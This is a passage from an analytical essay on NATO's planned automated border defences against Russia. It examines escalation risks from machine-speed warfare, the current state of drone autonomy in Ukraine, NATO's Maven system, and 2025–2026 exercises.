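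Real armies usually retreat or surrender long before they are all dead, and nobody knows whether four is a reasonable figure for the defender's advantage. The model mainly shows that a moderately successful uncrewed zone might still leave NATO facing the counter-offensive that the planners want to avoid.

### Grynkewich's theory of victory

On 12 October 2026 Grynkewich presented what he called NATO's "theory of victory" at the Warsaw Security Forum. He offered it as a common vision of how NATO would win, and not as an operational plan. According to Antena 3's *Suntem gata de luptă în seara asta*, it has three parts:

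- **Block.** Ground forces try to stop the invader at the point of contact, while air and naval forces try to win superiority over the battlefield.
- **Blunt.** If the attack continues, NATO uses advanced sensors, autonomous systems and other forces to keep it from gaining momentum.
- **Break.** If necessary, NATO destroys the attacking forces along with the command posts, supply networks and other systems that support them.

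Accounts differ on when the machines would be used. The Straits Times, which describes the unclassified document, reports that EFDI's drones would be part of the initial effort to block an incursion.

Grynkewich's main claim about escalation, as quoted in Duyvesteyn (2026), *A Theory of Victory?*, is that NATO does not seek "a strategic defeat" of its adversary and only needs to stop the attack. That requires the tactical and operational defeat of the forces used against NATO, "but no more". He argued that if NATO fought only those forces, the aggressor would be responsible for any further escalation. According to Defence24's *NATO's Theory of Victory. Gen. Grynkewich explains*, the intended result is that de-escalation becomes the attacker's only logical way out. Adnkronos' *Nato, il messaggio del comandante supremo* reports him as also saying that NATO keeps communication channels open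 to resolve misunderstandings.

Similarly, the think tank HCSS argues that trying to end the war in Ukraine by decisively defeating Russia militarily would risk nuclear escalation, so the war's end depends on Russia concluding that more fighting cannot improve its position.

Świerczyński's *Grynkewich w Warszawie i jego „teoria zwycięstwa” z Rosją* (2026) reports that some people in Poland were disappointed that General Grynkewich offered a firm but limited response instead of a plan to crush Russia. EPC's *NATO’s warfighting posture must hold Russia at risk* (2025) had earlier called for making clear that testing NATO anywhere would bring "devastating consequences". Adevărul objects that, by renouncing Russia's strategic defeat as a goal, NATO guarantees that an attacker risks only the forces it commits.

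One reply, suggested by Schelling's work, is that a threat gives an enemy a reason to stop only if stopping makes it safer. If Russian leaders believed that NATO would try to bring down their government whatever they did, they would have little reason to call off a failing invasion. If NATO promised beforehand not to try this, an invasion might look less risky. But Adevărul understates how much Russia would risk, because NATO's plan threatens much more than the invading troops.

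### Limited aims and distant targets

In the same speech Grynkewich promised to destroy "anything and everything" involved in an attack, according to the Greek site Newsbeast. The missile strikes in his plan would hit command posts and air defences in Kaliningrad, near St Petersburg and in Belarus. James Stavridis, who held Grynkewich's post from 2009 to 2013, calls "break" the most aggressive part of the plan. In an article carried by the Bulgarian site Actualno, he says it could involve massed Tomahawk cruise missiles, F-35 fighters and perhaps B-1 bombers, and that the targets could include supply lines.

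Defenders of the plan can answer that these targets support the invasion, and that Grynkewich set conditions under which NATO would blunt the attack only if it persisted and break the attacker only if necessary. Those conditions would help if leaders could pause between the stages to see whether Moscow was backing down, but Mint describes the missile strikes as happening at the same time as the fighting in the uncrewed zone. Waiting would also be militarily risky, because the missiles in Kaliningrad threaten the reinforcements NATO needs. A Russian commander watching missiles land near St Petersburg could not tell from the strikes that NATO's aims were limited, and would have to trust a speech or a phone call saying so.

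Murray raises a similar difficulty at the border. Because Estonia wants no Russian soldiers on its soil, he says, the "kill zone" could conceivably lie on Russia's side. Firing there might stop an invasion before it took any Estonian land. But a column still in Russia might be an exercise or a bluff, and opening fire before it crossed would mean NATO had started the war. Murray is speaking of strikes after deterrence has failed, and The Straits Times describes a NATO strategy that stresses avoiding involuntary provocation. Somebody therefore has to decide that deterrence has failed before the drones cross the border, because detecting a tank 5 kilometres inside Russia is not enough to establish that.

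### Stocks, factories and American help

Rosenberg thinks the hardest problem is industrial. He says NATO countries know what to build but cannot yet produce enough at an affordable price or replace losses quickly. An enemy's countermeasures can also exhaust a stockpile quickly. In another invented example, the zone must knock out 480 armoured vehicles to destroy 12 battalions of 40 vehicles each. That takes 4,800 drones if one in ten succeeds, but 19,200 if jamming reduces the rate to one in forty, and this covers only one sector and one wave of attackers. Struwe (2026), in *Lars Struwes ugeanalyse*, warns that NATO may overestimate its technological lead and underestimate how fast Russia learns.

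Stocks of expensive weapons are also low. The United States has sent Patriot interceptors and ATACMS missiles to the Middle East for its conflict with Iran, leaving shortages in Europe. EPC quotes Rutte's claim in 2025 that Russia produced as much ammunition in three months as NATO did in a year. The planners propose to buy cheap weapons in large numbers, shorten procurement and make some equipment near the front. This is plausible for drones but does little for the supply of Patriots. A shortage would also affect escalation, because a government that ran out of drones might have to choose between losing territory and firing missiles deep into Russia.

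Rosenberg concedes that NATO still depends heavily on the United States for long-range missiles, intelligence, air and missile defence, transport aircraft and command systems, but replies that mostly European units, including Finnish, Baltic, Polish, German and Dutch ones, would run the uncrewed zone. This answers only part of the objection, because the plan's later counterattack involves the US Army's V Corps, and suppressing Russian air defences relies on many of the capabilities he lists. Washington is considering cutting the forces it commits to Grynkewich's plans and has asked the allies whether they have more to commit. Without American help, Europeans might be able to run the border defences, which carry less risk of escalation than strikes near St Petersburg. But they would struggle to reopen the routes for reinforcements, so the zone would have to hold for longer with less support.

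### Sabotage and small seizures

Adevărul objects that planners designed "block, blunt, break" to stop armoured columns, not arsonists recruited over Telegram. Defence24's *Will NATO save the Baltic states in time?* argues that Russia does not need to defeat NATO in battle if it can divide the allies politically, and that sabotage and airspace violations already test their unity. Even a perfect border defence would be of little use against this effort to divide the alliance.

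NATO's strategy, as The Straits Times describes it, partly addresses this by including collective action against hybrid threats in deterrence. In Warsaw, Grynkewich also urged allies to be clear with Russia about their red lines, but in an earlier interview he said that NATO's leaders were deliberately ambiguous about what would trigger Article 5. Although that ambiguity may keep Moscow cautious about large attacks, it also lets Moscow test the threshold in small steps.

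A fair defence of EFDI is that it was only meant to address one danger. But Gândul's *Comandantul suprem al NATO în Europa avertizează Rusia* reports that Grynkewich himself calls the risk of a large attack "relatively low" while Russia is fighting in Ukraine, and he does not rule out something smaller. Murray thinks the hardest case would be Russian troops seizing a small part of a Baltic country, with Putin betting that NATO would not react. The uncrewed zone would suit an open attack by a few dozen vehicles much better than a hundred armed men without insignia walking into Narva, where most people speak Russian. A drone cannot easily tell such men from residents, and an error would kill the people NATO was trying to protect.

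### Stopping an attack and ending a war

Struwe also objects that halting an offensive does not end a war. Duyvesteyn makes the same criticism at greater length. She asks when Russia would give up fighting and seek peace, and finds no answer in Grynkewich's speech. In her view, NATO has a plan for winning battles where it needs a political aim. People inside NATO evidently see the gap too. Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's headquarters for long-term military development, reports that a central question at a three-day discussion was how to develop "a coherent political-strategic theory of victory".

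Rosenberg comes close to conceding the point. He argues from the war in Ukraine that Western planners wrongly assume Russia will give up after losing a certain share of its forces. By his account, Russia was losing more than 1,000 soldiers a day there and kept fighting. He does not know how to turn battlefield success against such an enemy into a lasting political result.

Denial could still improve NATO's bargaining position, since Russia would hold no allied land to trade. But it would not stop Russia from firing missiles at Riga after its army failed to cross the border. NATO would then have to decide whether to keep absorbing the strikes, destroy more launchers inside Russia or offer Moscow a way out.

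## The case that political decisions matter more than machine speed

NATO's governments would have to make that last choice in a meeting, which would take about as long whether drones or infantry had stopped the invasion. A third group of writers thinks decisions like this one determine how far a war spreads. They accept that machines will fight faster, but deny that this would make leaders lose control. They also doubt that good machines could keep a war limited if leaders wanted to widen it.

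### Technology as a tool of escalation

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied three Cold War cases and largely rejected the idea that new weapons cause escalation that would not otherwise happen. She calls technology an "intervening variable", something that comes between a cause and its effect. Leaders want to widen a war for political or military reasons, and a weapon may make this possible or speed it up. Sometimes they could not escalate without the weapon, but having it is rarely enough to make them do so.

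One of Talmadge's cases is MC 48, the strategy NATO adopted in 1954, which relied on massive nuclear retaliation against a Soviet attack. According to South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, she points out that the technology needed to carry out this threat was still rudimentary. By the time it had improved enough, policymakers were becoming more cautious about escalation. If better weapons had caused the threats, the threats should have grown as the weapons improved.

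The same article applies her argument to India and Pakistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and sent troops into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir a year later, but it used an old operational plan and pursued aims it had held before the tests. In 2019 India bombed a target inside Pakistan without the advanced Rafale fighters that its prime minister later said he had missed. In both cases the political aim seems to explain the decision to attack better than the equipment does.

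This evidence has limits. NATO and the Soviet Union never fought each other, so MC 48 shows how governments plan and threaten, not how they behave in war. Grauer (2020) notes in *Article Review 137* that Talmadge and the other contributors to the same journal issue mostly study one technology at a time, whereas armies will use several together. Talmadge makes an exception for weapons that seem to favour whoever strikes first, which can contribute to inadvertent escalation. According to South Asian Voices, this exception matters more between hostile neighbours with a contested border. The Baltic front is similar in that respect.

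Kroenig (2021) also puts politics first in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, arguing that states use new technology for ends they already have. Brookings' older *The role of AI in future warfare* includes a scenario that shows what this could mean in practice. Russia seizes a farming village in Estonia or Latvia, and NATO sends a large army to take it back. The army succeeds, and Moscow then has to choose between losing and using nuclear weapons. The scenario includes robots, but the nuclear danger comes from Russia's impending defeat and would exist without the robots.

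### Fast strikes and slow governments

The war in Ukraine offers some support for the claim that faster fighting does not speed up political decisions. Ukrainian units share a target's location over an encrypted network, and a free unit attacks it. Ukraine began asking the United States for ATACMS missiles in 2022, but President Biden did not allow it to fire them into Russia until November 2024. U.S. officials worried about escalation for much of that time, while the armies at the front kept finding faster ways to attack each other.

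But the United States was not under attack, so it could wait. An Estonian government with Russian troops on its territory would feel much more pressure. The example shows that a government can keep a political decision separate from the pace of battle, but not that every government would manage to.

*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce an opponent with conventional force in a nuclear crisis if it has a strong ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons and a conventional option that can succeed without crossing certain escalation thresholds. Few options will meet the second condition, because the restraint needed to avoid escalation makes it harder to inflict a defeat. Finding one is a political and military problem that faster targeting does not solve.

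### Jamming, bad data and shortages

Sceptics also doubt that automated forces would fight as fast as their designers hope. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide decision-making into data, prediction, judgment and action. AI makes prediction easier. In an example reported in Georgia Tech's *Lindsay Co-authors Article on AI, Warfare*, software can predict rain, but a person has to judge whether getting wet matters.

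*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) concludes that AI makes people more important in war. As AI makes prediction easier, the good data and clear judgment needed to use it become more valuable, and armies often lack both. An online shop can learn from millions of similar purchases, whereas an army has few examples of anything like a Russian invasion of Estonia. The abstract adds that enemies will try to attack the data and the judgment (quoted in Mind Matters, *Study*, 2022). Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect uncertainty and organisational friction instead of "rapid robotic wars".

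Their argument is strongest for headquarters, where staff must combine many reports and decide what they want to achieve. It is weaker for a single drone, because a commander can make the judgment beforehand, as a rule such as "attack any air defence radar in this area". The drone then only has to predict whether an object is a radar. Lindsay also leaves open whether machines will eventually take over some kinds of judgment.

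*1+1 ≠ 2*, an essay on what its abstract calls "digital friction", makes a related case about NATO. It argues against technological determinism, here the belief that superior technology guarantees success in battle. Electronic warfare, cyberattacks and attacks on the power grid can disable the networks that modern armies rely on. NATO also has to combine 32 national forces with different equipment, and it plans its purchases in four-year cycles while Russia and Ukraine adapt far more quickly. The essay's best historical example is the home-made roadside bomb, which forced much better equipped Western armies to give up the initiative on the ground.

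Kunertova (2026) writes in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that militaries train most models on synthetic data or data from past wars, which may not resemble the next one. An enemy can also flood a decision-support system with information that fits no pattern. The experts she consulted thought blinding the sensors on reconnaissance craft was among the most likely attacks. They considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data, algorithms and computers, because people fall for deception, have biases and lose skills they hand over to machines.

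However, friction does not always help leaders keep control. It slows forces that depend on a network, which gives armies a reason to buy weapons that work without one. In a Brookings scenario, hundreds of mobile sea mines off Riga would change position from time to time even if NATO had jammed their communications. Jamming could slow the war as a whole while leaving some of its weapons with less human supervision. The effect of shortages is also uncertain, since an army short of drones may have to pause, or its government may turn to long-range missiles instead.

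### What an enemy responds to

At a Washington workshop for Kunertova's study, which the Atlantic Council conducted with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, policy experts and scholars considered how to respond to a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. Their seven options ranged from diplomacy to a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Participants tended to choose diplomacy and electronic warfare first, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They agreed that using the nuclear weapon over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

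Workshop participants concluded that how escalatory an attack is depends on the target, the physical damage and whether anyone dies, and that using AI does not in itself make it more escalatory. They considered nearby enemy troops more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm attack.

This is useful evidence of how Western experts think, but it is weak evidence of how Moscow would react. The participants were discussing NATO's response, without the pressure of real deaths or public anger. Other research also gives more weight to the weapon used. Lin-Greenberg (2023), in *Evaluating Escalation*, ranks uses of force by their means, because states may regard a cyberattack and an air strike as different steps even when the damage is similar. That is compatible with the sceptics' claim that an enemy ignores whether software chose the target, because an autonomous drone may look the same as a remotely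 controlled one, while a missile is visibly different from a cyberattack.

### One radar, hit after four seconds or forty minutes

In a hypothetical case, a war has begun in south-eastern Estonia. On its second night, a NATO drone destroys a Russian air defence radar near Pskov and kills four of the crew. In one version, the drone's software recognises the radar's signal and launches the attack after four seconds. In the other, the drone circles for forty minutes while an officer, a lawyer and a general discuss the target, and then hits the same radar.

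The Russian government would know that the radar had stopped transmitting, that four soldiers were dead and, from the wreckage, what kind of drone had hit them. It would probably not know how long the decision to strike had taken. Russian specialists might notice that the drone had exchanged no signals with an operator, but that would not prove a machine had chosen the target, because an officer could have chosen it before take-off.

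Russian commanders would be more concerned about whether bombers were about to fly through the gap, and whether NATO was trying to blind Russia to a nuclear attack. Some radars and communications systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Acton (2018) calls this entanglement and warns that a non-nuclear attack on such a system could create a real risk of escalation, even if the attacker only wanted to win the conventional battle. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) also see a risk where states mix their nuclear and conventional warning systems. If the radar near Pskov served both forces, its loss would alarm Moscow in either version.

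So far the case supports the sceptics, but NATO's forty minutes matter because somebody could use them to cancel the attack. The lawyer might discover that the radar also warned of nuclear missiles, or the general might know that the two governments had just started talking. If the choice of target matters as much as the sceptics claim, it also matters whether anyone has time to reject a bad target. NATO could program its drones to spare dual-purpose radars, but this would protect only those it had already identified as dual-purpose.

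Speed also affects how many radars NATO hits at once. Suppose drones are circling near twelve of them. Software that took four seconds per radar could order all twelve attacks in 48 seconds, while a single team that spent forty minutes on each would need eight hours. Human planners can also schedule twelve strikes for the same minute, as air forces often do at the start of a campaign, but NATO's leaders would then know about the strikes in advance and could prepare a message to Moscow. If the drones chose their targets independently, those leaders might first hear about the attack from the Russians.

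### How speed can change a leader's choice

The best reply to the sceptics is that, although only leaders can decide to widen the war, machine speed can change what they believe has happened and which options they still have.

The twelve radars show how a belief could change. Suppose that Russian analysts start the night thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that NATO is about to launch a large air campaign against Russia. They think the loss of twelve radars within a minute is 90 per cent likely if a campaign is starting and 5 per cent likely if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives their new estimate:

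(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.67

The estimated probability of a campaign rises from 10 to 67 per cent. If losing one radar was 90 per cent likely with a campaign and 60 per cent likely without one, that loss would have raised the estimate only to about 14 per cent.

Now suppose an hour passes and no bombers appear, which is 10 per cent likely if there is a campaign and 90 per cent likely if there isn't. The estimate falls from 67 to 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why waiting can be valuable. Russia's leaders would make the decision themselves, but if they made it during that hour, they would believe a large attack was probably under way.

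Leaders could also have fewer options. The Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* argues that pressure to decide quickly speeds up each side's reactions, and that AI leaves less time and fewer ways to de-escalate. Before the strike, Moscow could have accepted a quiet halt. With dozens of soldiers dead and its air defences damaged, a halt would look more like surrender. Political scientists have a similar dispute about 1914, which Foreign Affairs (2024) mentions in introducing an essay on unintended war. Europe's governments chose to fight, but scholars still argue about how far military mobilisation plans pushed them into it.

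Technology can also mislead leaders before a war begins. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023) argues that emerging technologies gave Russia an inflated view of its strength before and during its war in Ukraine. But unfamiliar weapons may also make leaders cautious. Grauer reports Michael Horowitz's view that doubts about how reliable autonomous weapons are, and how the enemy's machines would respond, could discourage a first strike.

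Even Kunertova, whose workshop gives the sceptics some of their best evidence, says that the speed and opacity of AI can increase the risk of inadvertent escalation. She recommends that NATO agree beforehand on what would trigger a response and delegate authority for cases where time is short. Setting such rules would still be a political decision, but ministers would make it months earlier, without knowing which incident would trigger the rules.

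The sceptics' claim that leaders cause escalation is therefore better supported than their claim that machine speed matters little. The table sets out the different expectations that follow from their view and the two earlier ones.

| Disputed claim | Would favour the view that fighting escapes control | Would favour the view that autonomous defences contain a war | Would favour the view that politics matters more |
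|---|---|---|---|
| Clashes between machines grow by themselves | One false alarm sets off attacks by units that nobody ordered to fight | Fighting stays near the border and stops when the invaders stop | Clashes grow or fade as governments change their orders |
| Faster fighting leaves leaders less time | Governments retaliate before they know what happened | Drones delay the invasion until the North Atlantic Council has agreed what to do | Governments take as long to widen a fast war as a slow one |
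| Friction slows automated forces | Jammed weapons keep attacking without supervision | The uncrewed zone keeps working despite jamming and losses | Jamming and shortages soon force both armies back to slower methods |
| The enemy responds only to what was hit | Moscow reacts more strongly to the same damage when it comes all at once | Moscow gives up a failed invasion because NATO has hit only the forces involved | Moscow's response depends on the target and the deaths, however fast the strikes came |
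| Leaders widen wars for political reasons | Records show that leaders escalated because of an attack that nobody intended | Russia escalates when NATO tries to retake land, but not when NATO stops it at the border | Records show that leaders wanted to escalate first and then looked for the means |

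## How much of the fighting is automated today

All three views are about armies more automated than any that exist in December 2026. In Ukraine, software steers some drones through the last seconds of flight, but people still choose most of the targets. NATO uses AI in its headquarters and is still testing it in the machines meant for its eastern border. Generals and manufacturers tend to describe systems that haven't been built yet as if they were already in use.

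### Steering after the link is lost

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. The radio link often fails near the target, because jammers are close and hills and trees block the signal as the drone descends. With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a vehicle, puts a box around it on the screen and confirms. Software on the drone then looks for the boxed shape in each new video frame and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails.

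Terminal guidance software doesn't need to recognise what it is tracking, so if the pilot marks an ambulance, the drone will follow the ambulance. It can also lose a target behind smoke or switch to a similar vehicle parked next to it. A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon, since a person selected the target, but the pilot may be unable to call off the attack in the last seconds.

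In War Room's *Artificial Intelligence’s Growing Role in Modern Warfare*, David Kirichenko puts the accuracy of Ukrainian FPV drone strikes at 30–50 per cent without AI and around 80 per cent with it, but gives no source. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported a bigger increase, from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The starting figures may differ because some crews count drones brought down by jamming on the way to the target and others don't. Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial, so AI probably improves accuracy, but by an uncertain amount.

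Even the smaller improvement would matter a great deal to an army short of drones. At a hit rate of 80 per cent, hitting 100 vehicles takes about 125 drones, compared with 200 to 333 at Kirichenko's lower rates and 500 to 1,000 at Bondar's. An army can therefore have a strong reason to want this software even if it does not want machines to choose targets.

It is harder to say how common the software is. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion told Reuters that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year, so Auterion's kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred of them. Other suppliers add to the total, and Kirichenko quotes a price as low as 1,000 hryvnias (about $25) per drone. But the head of a Ukrainian robotics firm told him that poorly trained do-it-yourself kits had flooded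 the front in 2024 and quickly failed, so sales figures overstate use.

Russia has terminal guidance too. Videos from the Lancet, an attack drone made by the Russian firm ZALA, show a box closing around a vehicle and a message that the target is locked. Russian volunteers collect these videos, but units mostly publish their successes, so nobody can calculate a hit rate from them.

Both armies also counter jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jammers cannot disrupt the cable, and the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable limits range and can snag, and Kirichenko reports that countermeasures are coming. As long as these drones remain effective, they reduce some of the pressure to automate.

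### Finding targets without a pilot

Automatic target recognition goes further than terminal guidance. Engineers train software on labelled pictures until it can mark objects in a video that look like tanks, guns or people. Ukraine has plenty of material for this training, including 2 million hours of footage that the non-profit OCHI has gathered from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022. Usually the software shows its marks to an operator, who decides what to do. If the drone acts on the marks without waiting for the operator, it is an autonomous weapon.

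There is some evidence that drones have attacked without a human in the loop, though it is inconclusive. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link, but they did not establish that one had picked its own victim. In 2023 the developers of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told *New Scientist* that it had carried out some attacks on its own, a claim that rests on their word. Adam Ropelewski is therefore too confident when he writes in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) that there is no evidence of any nation using an AI-enabled weapon without a human in the loop.

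The best-known Russian case is the V2U attack drone, which Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 could search for and select targets by itself. Its analysts had taken one apart and found a small Chinese computer with an Nvidia processor, and they said the drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Wreckage is good evidence of a drone's hardware but weaker evidence of how much its software decides on its own, which the analysts could confirm only by extracting the code or watching the drone attack with no link to an operator. Ukraine also has a reason to stress the danger, because it wants Western governments to stop such chips from reaching Russia.

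Russian statements tend to overstate automation, because Moscow likes to appear advanced. In October 2024 it said it was deploying more AI-powered drones in Ukraine, according to a Reuters report that Ropelewski cites. "AI-powered" could mean anything from software that keeps a tracking box on a tank in the video feed to a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own.

Ukraine has allowed weapons more autonomy when their targets are unmanned. Ropelewski cites a June 2025 report on an automated turret that shoots at Shahed drones, the long-range attack drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. A Shahed has no crew and little else in the sky resembles one, so a false alarm does less harm than it would against vehicles on a road.

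Cooperative flight is the least developed of these abilities. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from a local company, Swarmer, more than 100 times. A typical group had three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. Soldiers chose the target, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. The company had tested groups of up to 25. Ukrainian specialists have also described V2Us flying in small groups, with coloured wings that may help their cameras tell one from another. These groups are far smaller than the massed swarms that Altmann and Sauer imagine facing each other in a crisis.

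Brigadier General Gent, the NATO land command officer, cites press reports that Ukraine captured a Russian position in April 2026 using only uncrewed systems (C4ISRNET). But soldiers may still have been steering them, and the ground robots Ukraine has been testing mostly need a driver. Two drone pilots whom Kirichenko quotes want people to stay in control of attacks. One would accept AI help with aiming, but only after a person has identified the threat.

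### Maven and NATO's headquarters

NATO's most important AI system is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It collects data from satellites, drones, radars and other sources, labels what it finds and puts it on a shared map. NATO had already bought it by July 2025, when General Donahue named it as the data-sharing system for the eastern border, according to Defense News' *Army Europe chief unveils NATO eastern flank defense plan* (2025). The Next Web's *NATO is building an AI ‘Kill Web’ to stop a Russian attack* describes how it is supposed to work there. A drone spots an armoured column, the system checks the sighting against satellite images, radar and ground sensors, and a commander picks a weapon based on the weapon's range and the target's value. At least in this description, Maven is a decision-support system.

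NATO declared the system ready for initial use in 2026, and all 32 members have access. It is less clear how much officers use it. Colonel Arnel David, who runs the rollout, complains in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that generals support the system but many mid-level officers would rather keep using PowerPoint.

The United States has already used Maven in a large war. DeCamp (2026), in *US Army Building “Autonomous Kill Webs” On Russia’s Doorstep*, cites a War on the Rocks analysis that says American forces used Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. DeCamp writes for a site that opposes American military policy, but many officers read War on the Rocks, where the claim originated. The claim doesn't establish how carefully people checked the target list. Iran's air bases are also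 fixed targets, unlike a moving Russian column.

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven identified tanks correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for American soldiers, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. Newer versions may do much better, but a commander in Estonia would still want to know how accurate they are in winter.

Military headquarters are also starting to use language models. Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* that the French Army has built one, called Berthier, for its staff officers. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in a November exercise with OpenAI's help. These tools don't fire weapons. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) calls the adoption of military AI across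 European NATO countries uneven.

NATO has made most progress with automation in its headquarters, as the exercise Steadfast Duel showed in October 2026. Libertad Digital's *La OTAN pone a prueba sus planes de defensa* (2026) reports that about 8,000 military and civilian staff took part, and that Maven helped their headquarters exchange information and build a common picture. One team used the exercise to study decision-making and how escalation develops. A linked American-led exercise, Avenger Triad, connected army corps headquarters to a computer simulation of more than 2.2 million friendly and enemy troops, according to Eurasia Review's *Exercise Avenger Triad 26 Enhances Security Along NATO’s Eastern Flank* (2026). The exercises could test whether staffs could absorb large amounts of data and agree on a plan, but not whether a drone could find a tank in a wet forest.

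### From Hedgehog to the cross-border test

In May 2025, more than 16,000 troops from 12 countries took part in Hedgehog 2025, a field exercise in Estonia. Jillian Kay Melchior wrote in the Wall Street Journal in February 2026 that a team of about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, had mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in half a day and made 30 other simulated strikes. NATO troops had left tents and vehicles in plain view. The Ukrainians used Delta, their country's battle-management system, which shows every unit what the others' drones have seen.

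Umpires scored the hits, so the numbers are rough. Hedgehog is still strong evidence that drones make a force easy to find. It provides almost no evidence about autonomy, because the Ukrainians won by sharing information quickly between people.

The British Army brought ASGARD, a prototype network that links sensors, AI software and attack drones, to the same exercise. The British government says ASGARD cuts the time needed to find and strike a target from hours to minutes, and it wants a much larger "digital targeting web" by 2027. The government's optimistic account is compatible with Melchior's, since striking faster does not hide one's own vehicles. A later British-led exercise, which Politico reported on 22 May 2026, was set in an imagined war in Estonia in 2030, so it shows what planners hope to have by then.

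Latvian troops tested ground robots that same month in Crystal Arrow, an exercise with around 2,500 soldiers. A Latvian officer said they were training to hold the border "kill zone" using only uncrewed systems, with infantry and artillery behind. Sensors and weapons worked together within one country's forces. NATO paid for the attending journalists' travel and accommodation, so their reports are likely to be favorable.

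By August, 650 people from 24 nations were testing counter-drone equipment in another Latvian exercise, Baltic Trust. Their main achievement was a common data language, SAPIENT, that let radars, jammers and command systems from different makers work together from detection to interception (Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems*). NATO had chosen the equipment that performed best in an earlier technical trial, according to NCIA (2026), the alliance's communications agency. NATO acknowledges in its notice for the exercise, *Baltic Trust (BATT26)* (2026), that live, integrated training with drones and counter-drone weapons is limited.

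The biggest trial of the autumn was FUSE, held in Latvia in October with more than 100 companies. Shephard Media's *NATO FUSE exercise plays out real-world scenario* reports that it combined data networks, AI-assisted targeting and drone defence in a scenario that included a drone swarm. NATO calls it an experiment, not a purchase, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*. Gent worries that countries facing drone incursions in peacetime have to consider where a drone will land before they shoot. A picture from FUSE in Cazalet (2026), *Destroying 9 million drones a year*, illustrates the problem by showing a target built to resemble a Shahed still gliding a long way after an interceptor had hit it.

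In May, Gent had also announced a more demanding test. By the end of 2026, at least two countries would pass data across a border through the EFDI network, so that a sensor in one could trigger a response in the other. He told Rozouvan that the network was still "in design and development" (*NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*, 2026).

The test had probably not happened by early December. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, visited FUSE and said he expected front-line units to have a working multi-nation chain against drone swarms "next year", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*. On 3 December Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting head of the US Army in Europe, listed recent progress, including a British-led integration event, programmers from 12 countries working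 at his headquarters, and an experiment in Romania that had joined three radars from different makers into one national air picture (UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*). He did not mention a shot across a border, which he probably would have done if one had taken place. LondonLovesBusiness' *‘Every sensor and shooter’ as NATO’s eastern flank prepares ‘one kill web’* quotes him calling shared data between every sensor and weapon "our goal".

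NATO artillery units already share live targeting data between countries through ASCA, an encrypted system that more than a dozen members use, and gunners from 23 nations trained together early in 2026 (Gosselin-Malo (2026), *US-led artillery drill combines NATO nations' firepower for mass effect*). The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) would add thousands of cheap sensors and greatly reduce human handling between detection and weapon. A first usable version of its counter-drone part should be ready in 2027 (Adamowski (2026), *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*), and the alliance wants the whole automated border zone by the end of that year if possible (Bondarieva and Tyshchenko (2026), *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus*). That schedule looks ambitious because, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fusion on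 paper or in practice*, data is still split between national systems and allies share it selectively.

### How long each step takes

Good measurements are rare. Officials usually compare a new system with an old one without saying when the clock starts.

| Step | Reported time or change | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joining three radars from different makers | Four days (UA.News) | An experiment, with no target to hit |
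| Setting up command systems for strikes by several nations | One-sixth of the time that earlier exercises needed (Gosselin-Malo) | An exercise, without the figure in minutes |
| Preparing targets | From "days and weeks" to "minutes" (DeCamp) | Norrie's description |
| Moving from information to a decision | More than 50 per cent less (IBTimes UK) | A NATO objective |

A small attack drone flying at about 100 kilometres an hour needs nine minutes to cover 15 kilometres. Suppose the decision takes ten minutes and NATO meets its objective by cutting this to five. The time from information to impact then falls by only about a quarter, from 19 minutes to 14. To get much below nine minutes, NATO would need faster weapons or drones already circling near the target. It would be most tempted to give advance permission to the circling drones.

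Nobody has published comparable times for the last step of the kill chain, checking what a strike did.

### What approval means at 1,500 targets a day

Brigadier General Thomas Lowin of NATO's land command promised in January 2026 that decisions on the use of force would always remain in human hands, according to MIA's *NATO to boost eastern flank stockpiles, deploy robotic defences* (2026). In the same interview, he said the border zone could include automated air defences. NATO's targeting programme at FUSE came with a similar promise of human control. Norrie, meanwhile, wants "autonomous kill webs at scale".

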